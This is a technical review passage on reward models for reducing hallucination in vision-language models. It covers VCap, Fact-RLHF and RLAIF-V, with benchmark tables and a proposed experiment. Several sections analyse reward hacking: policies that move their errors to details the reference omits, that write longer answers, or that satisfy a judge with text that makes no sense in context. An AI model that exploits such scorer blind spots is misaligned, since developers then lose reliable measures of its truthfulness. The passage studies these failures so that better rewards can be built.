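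This assumes that the reference's facts and the caption's claims are all drawn at random from the $N$ facts, with every fact equally likely. It also assumes that the reward model catches a false claim if and only if the claim is about a fact in the reference, and that the model always reads the image correctly for those facts.

Invented objects are hard to catch by comparing an answer with a caption. If an answer wrongly mentions limes, a caption could contradict it by saying what the fruit actually is. But a caption is unlikely to contradict an answer that invents a dog under the table, because captions describe what is in a picture and rarely list what is absent. A longer caption makes the reward model more likely to catch a wrong colour or count, but helps little with invented objects. For the 80 classes in COCO, object labels are better evidence that an object is absent.

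### When false claims avoid the reference

A 20-fact reference catches at least one of three false claims about 79% of the time, as long as either the false claims or the facts in the reference are random. For example, if the false claims are random, the rate holds even when the reference always describes the most prominent things. The calculation fails when both follow patterns and the false claims involve details that references tend to omit.

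Suppose 20 of the 50 facts are prominent and 30 are minor, and that references hold 18 prominent facts and 2 minor ones. Three false claims about prominent facts can't all escape, because the reference omits only two of those facts. If the three claims concern minor facts, the chance of catching any of them is

$$1 - \frac{28}{30}\times\frac{27}{29}\times\frac{26}{28} \approx 19\%$$

instead of 79%. Training would then remove false claims about prominent things and leave most of the others. The completeness score may even add to them. It rewards the policy for covering whatever a reference might mention, so the policy has reason to write more minor details, including ones it can't see well.

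References that never mention some kinds of detail also change the goal of training. True claims about those details aren't rewarded and false ones aren't penalized, however many images the policy trains on. Lu and colleagues' result that a weak reference doesn't change that goal holds only if every fact has some chance of appearing in a reference.

Across the six captioning models that Hu and colleagues tested, the share of content contradicted by the reference was about 10 percentage points higher in the middle of a caption than in its first quarter. They explain that captions open with the obvious content and then move on to finer attributes, smaller objects and relations. So errors seem to be more common among the details that a short reference would omit, although the references in this study were detailed enough to reveal them.

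Training may also shift a model's errors to details that the reference can't check. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a possible case in *CCCaption*. They trained a captioning model with a reward for answering questions about the image, as CapRL does, and correctness dropped markedly late in training while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to the policy learning to answer the questions while hallucinating details that no question covered.

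One remedy is to add a second reward that splits the caption into short claims and has a model check up to five of them against the image. Training without it lowered correctness slightly on one set of images, from 82.3 to 81.9, but raised it on another, from 64.5 to 65.8. Training with both rewards raised correctness to 83.1 and 66.7. A question-based reward also lacks VCap's penalty for contradictions, so VCap might preserve correctness better.

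The closest test of a caption-based reward, by Hu and colleagues, is mildly reassuring. They repeated their check of unmatched sentences after training with PAGER. The false share rose from 4% to 5%, and the correct share rose from 8% to 14%. The number of unmatched sentences fell from about 210 to 130, so the number of false ones went from roughly 8 to 7. With about 100 sentences checked per model, they could have missed a moderate shift, and the check covered only the last quarter of each caption. Lu and colleagues report no such check for VCap, so the assumption behind their formulas remains untested for their own policy.

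### What training with VCap achieved

Lu and colleagues tested their image captions on two benchmarks. CapMAS rates factuality and coverage, and DecapBench measures precision and recall. The second round of training used new references written by the model from the first round.

| Model | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 76.25 | 71.30 | 82.73 | 55.61 |
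| After one round of VCap | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| Retrained on regenerated references | 86.42 | 74.18 | 86.42 | 60.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.99 | 73.92 | 86.27 | 60.08 |

Truthfulness and coverage both improved, which many rewards in earlier sections failed to achieve. The reinforcement learning itself seems to matter, because factuality rose only to 77.02 when the team instead used the same reward to pick the best of eight captions by the untrained model and fine-tuned on those.

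Results on video are more mixed. On VCapsBench, coverage rose from 71.7 to 83.0 after one round, but the inconsistency rate also rose, from 11.8 to 14.0. Lu and colleagues point out that a more detailed caption has more chances to be wrong.

Annotators also checked the captions that five models wrote for 500 images. For each caption, Qwen3-VL-235B proposed errors and omissions by comparing it with the other four captions, and the annotators confirmed or rejected each proposal. They confirmed 494 errors in VCap's captions, compared with 442 in Seed 2.0 Pro's, 576 in Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 593 in Qwen3.5-397B's and 996 in GPT-5.4's. They ranked VCap first overall, with an average position of 2.27 out of 5.

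This comparison has the same blind spot as the reward and probably favours VCap. VCap's captions average 1,511 words, while the other models average between 351 and 497. A false detail in a long caption is less likely to be caught when the captions it is compared with are a third as long, whereas the other models' captions were compared with VCap's long ones. Even so, VCap had nearly as many confirmed omissions as Seed 2.0 Pro (4,137 against 4,289), so much of its extra length evidently did not cover facts that the other captions contained.

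The same annotations show how well the reward matches human judgment. For each pair of models, Lu and colleagues counted the images on which the reward and the annotators preferred the same caption. Agreement averaged 61.1% and ranged from 49.3% for Seed 2.0 Pro against Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71.7% for VCap against GPT-5.4. They compare this with 50% for random choice, but they also count ties as agreement, which raises the agreement an uninformative scorer would reach.

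The reward gave VCap an average rank of 1.46, much better than the 2.27 that annotators gave it. A policy trained to maximize one scorer's ratings tends to score higher with that scorer than with others, which may explain part of the gap.

### Removing the reference or the image

To find out what each part of the reward contributes, Lu and colleagues repeated the first round of training with parts removed.

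| Version | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DecapBench precision | DecapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 81.48 | 73.95 | 87.80 | 58.83 |
| Without the reference caption | 76.27 | 70.24 | 85.80 | 53.24 |
| Without the image | 81.37 | 73.77 | 86.87 | 56.45 |
| Without the correctness score | 76.03 | 73.34 | 86.96 | 58.64 |
| Without the completeness score | 80.98 | 72.94 | 87.91 | 55.26 |

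When the reward model saw only the image and not the reference, training did not change factuality on CapMAS, and both measures of coverage fell below the untrained model's. Precision on DecapBench still rose by about 3 points. The CapMAS results agree with the earlier result that Gemini found fewer errors without a reference. Removing the reference also hurt performance the most on video.

Removing the image changed factuality by only 0.11 points, which could easily be noise. The image helped more on DecapBench, where it added about 0.9 points of precision and 2.4 of recall. On this evidence, the image check meant to correct a faulty reference contributed much less than the reference did.

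That is surprising because the first-round references came from the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model that the team then trained. The policy could therefore, in principle, have produced everything in the references itself. In the version without the image, the reward model was comparing one Qwen3-VL-8B caption with another, and this still raised factuality by 5 points.

A likely explanation is that a model's true statements tend to recur when it describes an image again, while many of its invented details change. If the awning is green in one caption and blue in another, at least one caption is wrong. Penalising such conflicts favours claims that the model makes consistently. It can't remove an error that the model makes every time, like the rider on the empty motorcycle, because both captions would contain it. Catching that error requires a reward model that sees the image and doesn't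 make the same mistake.

### References written by the trained model

For the second round, the first-round model wrote new references for all the images, and Lu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-VL-8B against them. By their formulas, longer and more accurate references should catch more false claims. In the 50-fact example, lengthening the reference from 5 facts to 20 raises the average number caught from 0.3 to 1.2.

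Factuality rose by another 4.9 points and recall by 2.1. Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent on every metric, but precision on DecapBench fell from 87.80 to 86.42. Factuality and precision both measure truthfulness, and they moved in opposite directions, so it isn't clear how much more truthful the second model is.

Errors can get through, as in one of their own examples, a street scene with three pedestrians that they present as a case of growing detail without new hallucinations. The original reference has all three walking from left to right, but the first-round caption has them walking from right to left, so at least one of the two is wrong. The second-round caption describes three pedestrians, two of them slightly ahead of the third, and then a single pedestrian further to the right, which seems to count one person twice.

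If the first-round model's mistakes enter the new references, a policy that repeats them will score higher on completeness unless the reward model detects them by checking the image. The ablations covered only the first round, so they don't show whether this check becomes more important once the references come from an already trained model.

*CapProbe* (2026) also warns that evaluation can be circular, because GPT-style models often write the reference captions that other language models then use for scoring. *ClaimDiff-RL* faces the same risk because Gemini 3 Pro wrote its fine-tuning captions and references and then judged the results. A human caption or dataset label can at least contradict a mistake that all the models share.

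## How much reward hacking the added facts prevent

A reward model that sees facts about the image should be harder to exploit than one that doesn't. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained the same 7B policy with a plain 13B reward model and with Fact-RLHF. Fact-RLHF did somewhat better on three of four benchmarks, but the differences are small, and the two setups differed in more than the captions.

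### The comparison with plain RLHF

MMHal-Bench, the team's own 96-question hallucination test, covers 12 object topics and eight types of question, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about something that isn't in the picture. The team chose questions that made the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. A text-only GPT-4 judge rates each answer from 0 to 6. Answers with a hallucination get 0 to 2, depending on how informative they are, and answers without one get 3 to 6.

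LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness with about 100 questions. GPT-4 rates the model's answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. A score of 94 means the model received 94% of the rating that the text-only GPT-4 received, and scores above 100 are possible.

POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects, has 3,000 questions, and its score is the F1 of the "yes" answers. MMBench tests general visual abilities with multiple-choice questions, and the team used 1,031 of them.

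| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (LLaVA-SFT+) | None | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

With the 13B reward model, Fact-RLHF scored 0.3 higher than plain RLHF on MMHal-Bench, 0.7 higher on LLaVA-Bench and 2.5 higher on MMBench, but 1.2 lower on POPE. Replacing the 7B reward model with the 13B one had already produced most of the improvement on LLaVA-Bench. On MMBench, Fact-RLHF recovered most of the points that plain RLHF had lost, but still scored below the fine-tuned model.

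The MMHal-Bench result matters most, but it is fragile. The paper's detailed results give Fact-RLHF a score of 2.05, so its lead over the rounded score of 1.8 is between 0.2 and 0.3. The paper also gives two scores for the original 7B LLaVA, 1.3 in the ablation and 1.55 in the detailed results. The model's other three scores match across the paper, so both figures presumably describe the same model. If so, the same model's score can vary by about as much as Fact-RLHF's lead.

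There is no such comparison for the 13B policy, where it would be more informative because the reward model has few advantages over that policy besides the captions.

### The length explanation

Sun and colleagues think the model trained with plain RLHF raised its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The scores fit this explanation, since plain RLHF with the 13B reward model gained 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 may score longer answers higher, and gained nothing on MMHal-Bench.

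The paper doesn't report the average length of the two policies' answers, and comparing those would be the direct test. Fact-RLHF evidently didn't keep answers short. When asked the gender of the person on a motorcycle that had no rider, LLaVA-SFT+ gave an 11-word answer and LLaVA-RLHF gave an 82-word one. The longer answer notes that the image shows only a parked motorcycle, but then discusses what gender the rider could be. In an example from *RLHF-V*, LLaVA-RLHF takes three paragraphs to answer that a photograph was taken in the daytime.

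In another example, the extra text may be inaccurate. For a photograph taken in a Houston airport, LLaVA-RLHF identifies the airport as George Bush Intercontinental and says that a large sign gives that name. The human reference answer mentions only a slogan, "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Sun and colleagues present LLaVA-RLHF's answer as an example of greater helpfulness, but the airport's name may be a guess.

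Even if plain RLHF did exploit length, the captions may not be what helped. Fact-RLHF also includes the rule-based terms for length and correctness, and the paper doesn't test the captions or the rules alone. It also doesn't specify whether the plain RLHF runs used the length term. If they didn't, that term alone could explain why Fact-RLHF was less prone to padding its answers. The correctness term rewards right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it could similarly explain the gain on MMBench, which consists of such questions. The ablation therefore measures only the combined effect of these additions, and the captions' share of it is unknown.

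### The share of answers with a hallucination

The counts in the table below are calculated from the reported shares of MMHal-Bench answers in which GPT-4 found a hallucination.

| Model | Average score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% (64 of 96) |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% (65 of 96) |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% (53 of 96) |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% (55 of 96) |

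Training with Fact-RLHF did not reduce the share of answers with hallucinations at either model size. The average score rose because GPT-4 found the answers more informative. The 7B model's total rating across all 96 answers rose by about 28 points after training. A change in 14 answers from "not informative, with hallucination" (0) to "very informative, with hallucination" (2) would produce that increase.

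The results by question type are erratic. Comparison questions account for 12 of the 28 points. On questions about something that isn't in the picture, like the one about the motorcycle's rider, the 7B model's score fell from 2.08 to 1.83, while the 13B model's rose from 1.75 to 2.67. Each type has only 12 questions, so a single answer can move its average by up to half a point.

The facts may still have prevented reward hacking. Plain RLHF might have increased the share of hallucinated answers. Its average score stayed at 1.8, so if its answers became more informative, more of them must also have contained hallucinations. Fact-RLHF may have prevented such an increase without reducing the share below its starting level. The paper doesn't give the share for plain RLHF, which would settle the question.

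Short or evasive answers can also score well on this scale, another weakness that Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A model that replied "I can't tell" to every question should get a 3 each time, the score for uninformative answers without hallucinations, and its average would beat every model in the paper. In a less extreme case from the ablation, adding only yes-or-no questions from VQA-v2 to LLaVA's fine-tuning data raised its MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 2.0, nearly as high as Fact-RLHF's, but lowered its LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to 30.4. (Adding only multiple-choice questions caused a similar drop on LLaVA-Bench but lowered the MMHal-Bench score to 1.1, so terse answers don't always score well.) The team recommends using the two benchmarks together for this reason. LLaVA-RLHF scored well on both, so evasion probably doesn't explain its results.

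POPE gives better evidence of a change in behaviour, although its headline score fell. After training, the 7B model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions instead of 47.1%. If half of the questions are about absent objects, the reported accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply these error rates:

| Model | Says an absent object is present | Misses an object that is present |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 14% | 20% |
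| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 9% | 25% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 5% | 27% |

Both models made about a third fewer false claims that an object was present, but both missed more real objects. Their overall accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less, so they became more cautious but no better at telling what was in the image. This is a mild form of the trade-off in rewards that teach a policy to name fewer objects. It is an improvement for someone who mainly wants fewer invented objects, but F1 doesn't show it because F1 also penalizes missed objects.

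This shift might have come from the captions, from the correctness term, which covers yes-or-no questions like POPE's, or from the human preference for answers with fewer hallucinations. The plain RLHF policy had the same F1 as the fine-tuned model, so it may not have become more cautious, but the paper doesn't break that score down.

### Blind votes and filtered training data

Sun and colleagues also had three people compare answers from LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF without knowing which model had written which.

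| Preferred answer | 7B models | 13B models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 20 | 11 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 35 | 49 |
| Tie | 41 | 36 |

Excluding ties, LLaVA-RLHF won 64% of the comparisons at 7B and 82% at 13B. The 13B result is convincing. The team reports a p-value of 0.022 for the 7B result, but a two-sided sign test on the same votes gives about 0.06, which is borderline.

This is good evidence that people liked the 13B model's answers better after reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, since the team cites the study as evidence of helpfulness and a reader may prefer an answer for its detail. LLaVA-RLHF's lead in the votes was also larger at 13B than at 7B, while its lead on the hallucination benchmark, MMHal-Bench, was larger at 7B (0.29) than at 13B (0.10). The study didn't include a plain RLHF model, so it doesn't measure what the captions contributed.

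In a preliminary experiment, the team used the Fact-RLHF reward model to filter out 70%, 50% or 30% of LLaVA's training data, then fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. The resulting models scored 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 for the original, and scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed.

If hallucinated dialogues are a major cause of LLaVA's errors and the reward model can identify them, filtering should have helped more. Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why it didn't. Fine-tuning on good examples never penalises the model for its own hallucinations, and the reward model may not be good enough. Another possible reason is that LLaVA's dialogues are themselves based on captions. Their errors may often concern details that the captions don't specify, and a reward model given the same captions would have trouble finding those errors. The experiment can't distinguish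 between these explanations, but it provides no evidence that the captions made the reward model reliable at detecting hallucinations.

### Measurements by other teams

*RLHF-V* includes LLaVA-RLHF 13B in its comparisons. Its annotators checked answers for hallucinations by hand on two tests, MMHal-Bench and MHumanEval. MHumanEval combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions with 50 image descriptions. A third test, Object HalBench, checks the objects named in detailed descriptions against COCO labels. All figures are the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination.

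| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 63.0 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 46.3 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated less than the original LLaVA on all three tests. Some of that improvement must come from its better fine-tuning data, since LLaVA-SFT+ had already improved on LLaVA before any reinforcement learning.

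LLaVA 1.5, a later version built on the same language model as LLaVA-RLHF, had no preference training. It hallucinated more than LLaVA-RLHF on Object HalBench and considerably less on the two tests with human ratings. Even the ranking on invented objects depends on the test, since annotators found them in 37.7% of LLaVA-RLHF's MHumanEval responses and 30.8% of LLaVA 1.5's. The two models also had different training data. The comparison therefore shows only that other changes to a model can matter at least as much as Fact-RLHF, not that captions of COCO images protect against little besides invented COCO objects.

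*RLHF-V* also tests something close to the problem that captions should solve, which is that models guess objects from what a scene usually contains. It takes the ten most common objects in each of four kinds of scene, such as living rooms and streets, and compares how often each model invented them across all images with how often it did so in the scenes where they are typical. LLaVA-RLHF invented typical living-room objects at a rate of 23.7% across all images and 34.5% in living rooms. Averaged over the four scenes, the rate rose by 5.2 percentage points for LLaVA-RLHF, 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V. LLaVA-RLHF thus relied less than LLaVA 1.5 on what a scene usually contains, which is consistent with captions penalising plausible guesses, but it still often invented typical objects.

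The human labels may limit how much captions can help. In *RLHF-V*, a model trained on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons hallucinated at about the same rate as one trained on only 200 of the paper's own annotations, in which people corrected the false segments. That experiment used neither captions nor a separate reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about Fact-RLHF.

GPT-4 also found fewer hallucinations than human annotators did. On the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, it found them in 57% of LLaVA-RLHF 13B's answers, while the *RLHF-V* annotators found them in 65.6%. Sun and colleagues had compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on two other models' answers and reported 94% agreement. The *RLHF-V* team considered GPT-4 unreliable for detecting hallucinations because the benchmark's image annotations are incomplete, and used it only to rate how informative the answers were.

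*RLAIF-V* (2024), which trains vision-language models on feedback from open-source models, introduces a benchmark meant to fix this. In RefoMB, GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a human-checked description of the image that averages 706 words. When people reviewed 100 of its comparisons, they agreed with 96, against 85 for MMHal-Bench. On the 99 questions of the development set, *RLAIF-V* gives these win rates against GPT-4V:

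| Model | Trustworthiness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 36.9% | 16.2% |

LLaVA-RLHF had the lowest trustworthiness of the models tested, but its overall win rate was slightly higher than LLaVA 1.5's. The judge measures trustworthiness by the number of hallucinations in a response, which disadvantages long answers. One would expect this result from a model that had learned to write fuller answers without becoming much more accurate, but the comparison doesn't include plain RLHF or LLaVA-SFT+.

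Some published comparisons with LLaVA-RLHF don't include Fact-RLHF. In the ViGoR paper, Yan and colleagues report that their method scored 1.6 on MMHal-Bench and 83.8 on POPE. They list LLaVA-RLHF at 1.4 on MMHal-Bench and give it two POPE scores, 78.2 and 82.7. In Sun and colleagues' ablation, 1.4 and 78.2 are the scores of plain RLHF without the extra fine-tuning data, and 82.7 is its POPE score with that data. Fact-RLHF scored 2.1 on MMHal-Bench and 81.5 on POPE.

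Yan and colleagues say they chose the MMHal-Bench figure to exclude the effect of extra fine-tuning data, which is a fair reason, but the choice also excludes the captions. Their results support the claim that ViGoR beats a plain reward model, but they don't show whether its sentence-by-sentence scoring beats a reward model that is given facts.

### A reference answer delays hacking in a text model

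A more direct way to study reward hacking is to watch for when it starts, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did in *Echo-N1* while training a text-only chatbot to respond with empathy. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that outputs a single number, and used it for reinforcement learning in two ways. One run used the model's raw score for the chatbot's response as the reward, and the other used the estimated probability that the response was better than a fixed, high-quality reference answer.

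The reference answer delayed reward hacking by about a third but did not prevent it. With the raw score, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples, when the reward rose sharply and the responses grew rapidly longer. With the reference answer, the same thing happened after about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly before then.

This is weaker evidence for privileged context than it first appears, because the form of the reward changed too. If WorldPM computes the probability in the usual way from two separate scores, the reward is

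$$R = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. For a given prompt, $r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$ is a constant, so the reference can't change which of two responses gets the higher reward. It only limits the benefit of an extreme score. A lead of 3 over the reference already gives a reward of 0.95, and extending the lead to 10 adds less than 0.05. That alone could slow a policy down. Converting the reward into a simple win or loss also delayed hacking, which supports this explanation. A caption in Fact-RLHF works differently, because the reward model processes it together with the answer and it can reverse the ranking.

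The same project includes a comparison more similar to Fact-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues trained two judges to recognise whether a message sounded human. One was given only the message, while the other was also given the preceding conversation. The judge without the conversation was slightly more accurate on the test set (90.8% against 89.5%) and far more accurate on a set of outputs from earlier reward hacking (90.6% against 31.3%). But only the judge with the conversation was usable for training. Training with the other judge led to severe hacking, as the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding messages that made no sense in the conversation.

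The chatbot also had the conversation, so it wasn't privileged context. But the result suggests that giving a scorer something to check an answer against can matter more than its accuracy on a fixed test. Similarly, WorldPM chose the better response in 98% of test pairs but was hacked within a few thousand samples. The Fact-RLHF reward model's 65% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether it resists hacking well or poorly.

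### An experiment that would isolate the facts

The VCap ablation removed the reference caption but kept the rest of the reward, so for images it is closer to a controlled test than the comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. Xiao and colleagues compared a fact list with a vision-language judge, but they also changed the judging model. The VCap ablation and Xiao and colleagues' comparison both favoured the facts, but they report only final scores on automatic benchmarks.

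Final scores can be misleading about hacking. A single test of the Echo-N1 chatbots after 3,500 samples would have made the reference answer look completely effective, but after 5,000 samples it might have looked useless. An experiment has to measure the policy repeatedly during training to show whether hacking was prevented or only delayed.

A suitable experiment could start with one fine-tuned policy and train three reward models on the same human comparisons. They would have the same size and starting weights, and would differ only in the text supplied with each image:

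| Reward model | Added text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Shows how much hacking occurs without facts |
| Mismatched | Captions of a different image | Controls for the longer input |
| Informed | Captions of the right image | Shows the effect of the facts |

Each reward model would then train its own copy of the policy, with the same prompts, KL penalty and rule-based terms. Repeating all three runs without the rule-based terms would show how much those terms contribute, and whether captions help only when the reward also penalizes length.

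At regular intervals, annotators who can see the images but don't know which reward model was used would mark every claim in a sample of answers as true or false. The images should be ones that none of the reward models saw in training. Hacking would show up as a learned reward that keeps rising while the annotators find more false claims or fewer true ones. The best comparison would be between policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, since one reward may change the policy faster than another.

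The annotators should also note whether the captions address each claim. If Fact-RLHF works as intended, false claims that the captions contradict should be rarer with the informed reward model than with the other two. False claims about details that the captions omit should change much less, and they might even increase if the policy learns which claims the reward model can't check. A similar drop in both kinds would suggest that the policy had mainly learned to say less.

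The sample has to be much larger than MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions. If each policy answers different questions, annotators would need to check about 1,500 answers per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hallucinated answers from 60% to 55%. With 96 answers per policy, they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Using the same questions for every policy would reduce the number of answers needed, but probably not to 96.

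Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, because two reward models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. The human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF are public, so such an experiment would mainly need computing time and people to check the answers.

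## Scoring answers when no ground truth exists

The rewards described so far need images that people or models have already described or labelled. Many images that a developer might want to train on have no descriptions, and a scorer that ranks answers for users never has them. The scorer then has to judge answers without descriptions or get them from another model, which can make mistakes.

### Where facts are missing

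Users' own photographs come without captions, as do most images of a new kind, such as screenshots of a new app or pictures from an unfamiliar type of microscope. For common objects, Nguyen and colleagues used detectors in place of annotations and still got over 80% of the reduction in hallucinated captions, but a detector trained on everyday photographs is little help with a microscope slide.

A long video may have a description, but a short one covers only a small part of the video. If a video contains 1,000 facts and its description includes 20 of them, VCap's formulas give an average of 0.06 false claims caught out of three, compared with 1.2 for an image with 50 facts, 20 of them described.

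Some questions have no single correct answer to compare a response with. If a user asks how to make a room look warmer, a reward model can use a caption of the room to detect a suggestion that mentions a fireplace the room doesn't have, but the caption isn't enough to determine which of two sensible suggestions is better.

A product also lacks ground truth when it generates several answers to a user's question and shows the one with the highest score, so it needs a scorer that uses only the question and the response. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test of reward models for text, calls such a scorer reference-free, and calls one that also gets a known answer reference-based.

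### A caption-trained reward model without captions

Sun and colleagues always give their reward model facts to use in scoring. If a developer reused it to rank answers about users' photographs, the "Factual Information" line would be empty, and the model could not have learned from its training comparisons how to interpret an empty line.

The model might treat missing captions as captions that mention nothing. In the helmet example, a model trained with captions that mention 90% of helmets would then subtract about 0.92 from the score of any answer that mentions one. Without captions, it should instead add the original bonus of 1.39, because the detail is true four times out of five. Alternatively, the model might rely on the image and the answer's wording, and make the same errors as a plain reward model.

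*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding a reference answer to the input of ordinary text reward models. Skywork-Reward-27B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 61.9% on language-processing tasks and from 76.9% to 60.0% on multilingual ones, but barely changed on harmlessness. InternLM2-Reward-20B lost 2 to 5 points in all three categories. A reference should make the task easier, so the unfamiliar input probably caused the losses. Taking captions away from a model that learned with them both changes the input and removes information, so it could reduce accuracy more.

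A developer could avoid the mismatch by hiding the captions in a random share of the training comparisons. The reward model would then learn to score answers with and without captions, but without them it would still be no better than a plain reward model.

### Captions written by a stronger model

A stronger model can write the missing reference captions, and the scorer can use them just as it would use human-written ones. ClaimDiff-RL and VCap both train on model-written references.

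*RLAIF-V* reports that the image descriptions GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted for RefoMB could be incomplete or wrong. GPT-4V described each of the 120 images in response to six prompts, which covered different aspects and asked for at least 700 words each, and GPT-4 merged the results. Annotators then added details and corrected errors in at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each description.

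The team also decided against using GPT-4V as the judge because it often got the presence and number of objects wrong. Captions written by GPT-4V could introduce the same errors into a reward.

Random errors do less harm in a reward than in a benchmark, but systematic errors are as harmful in captions as in a detector's output. If the captioning model regularly counts four people as three, the policy gets a higher reward for answering three.

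### Checking an answer claim by claim

*RLAIF-V*'s training method uses no reference text. The checker gets the image and one short claim at a time:

1. The policy answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds. The answers are similar in style, so they differ mostly in content.
2. Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, splits each answer into factual claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clock reads around 11:20.
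3. An open vision-language model answers each question from the image. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
4. The answer's score is $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$, where $n_{\text{rej}}$ is the number of rejected claims. Answers with different scores form pairs, and the policy learns from the pairs through DPO.

The team repeated the procedure four times, with 4,000 prompts and new answers from the latest policy each time. They tried it with a stronger checker and with a policy that checked its own answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination, before and after training.

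| Policy | Checker | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5 → 10.5 | 67.1 → 44.5 | 63.5 → 32.3 |
| OmniLMM 12B | Itself | 19.4 → 4.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 | 36.5 → 32.3 |

The 7B policy ended up hallucinating less than its checker, which scored 12.6, 53.4 and 34.4 on the three tests. This fits Jing and Du's argument that a model hallucinates less when it gives short verdicts than when it writes descriptions.

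In a separate experiment, the team compared several sources of preference labels and asked people whether they agreed with them. (The agreement figures count ties in the labels' favour.)

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Object HalBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, checked by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6 |
| Separate claims, checked by OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V's ratings, from an existing dataset | 92.3% | 37.9 |
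| One overall score per answer from an open model | 66.7% | 53.1 |

Training on overall scores left the policy's score about where it started, at 53.1 compared with 54.5. Splitting the answers therefore mattered more than the choice of checker, although the smaller checker did noticeably worse.

Like a precision-only reward, this score gives no credit for coverage. To keep answers from becoming shorter, the team drops pairs in which the winning answer is too short until the average difference in length is less than one word. They also tried scoring answers by the share of claims rejected instead of the number. Human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was twice as high (27.1 against 13.3), probably because adding several obvious true claims to an answer lowers the share that is rejected.

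Developers soon used RLAIF-V's claim checking to reduce hallucination in a released family of small vision-language models, described in *MiniCPM-V* (2024).

A policy trained this way can also rank its own answers at deployment. DPO implicitly trains a reward function, and the team uses it in the form

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

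where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before DPO and $T$ is the number of tokens. Answers score well if training made their words more probable. Picking the best of 32 answers lowered the 7B policy's hallucination rate on MHumanEval from 44.5% to 39.7%, and picking the best of 16 lowered the 12B policy's from 35.6% to 29.5%. Dividing by $T$ keeps the score from favouring short answers. When the 12B policy's reward chose among 64 answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B, its choice was 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary answer without the division, and 3.9 words longer with it.

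### A small scorer trained on the model's own labels

A large model is too slow to check every claim while an answer is being written. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small scorer that needs only the image and a phrase.

LLaVA 1.5 7B first describes COCO images. To produce more errors, the team adds noise to some images and prompts the model to add plausible objects. A program splits the descriptions into phrases, and the same LLaVA model judges whether each phrase matches the clean image. It labels about 400,000 phrases as accurate and 40,000 as hallucinated. A copy of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, then learns to score the accurate phrases higher. Verdicts LLaVA was unsure of get less weight.

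The team uses the scorer while the policy generates text, not for reinforcement learning. They found that hallucinations are most common at the start of a phrase, so their method, Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD), intervenes there. It tries the five most probable first tokens and keeps the first phrase whose score passes a threshold. If none does, it retries with a growing penalty on words that the policy would also generate for a distorted image.

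Zhang and colleagues report these results on AMBER:

| Model | Hallucinated share of named objects | Captions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
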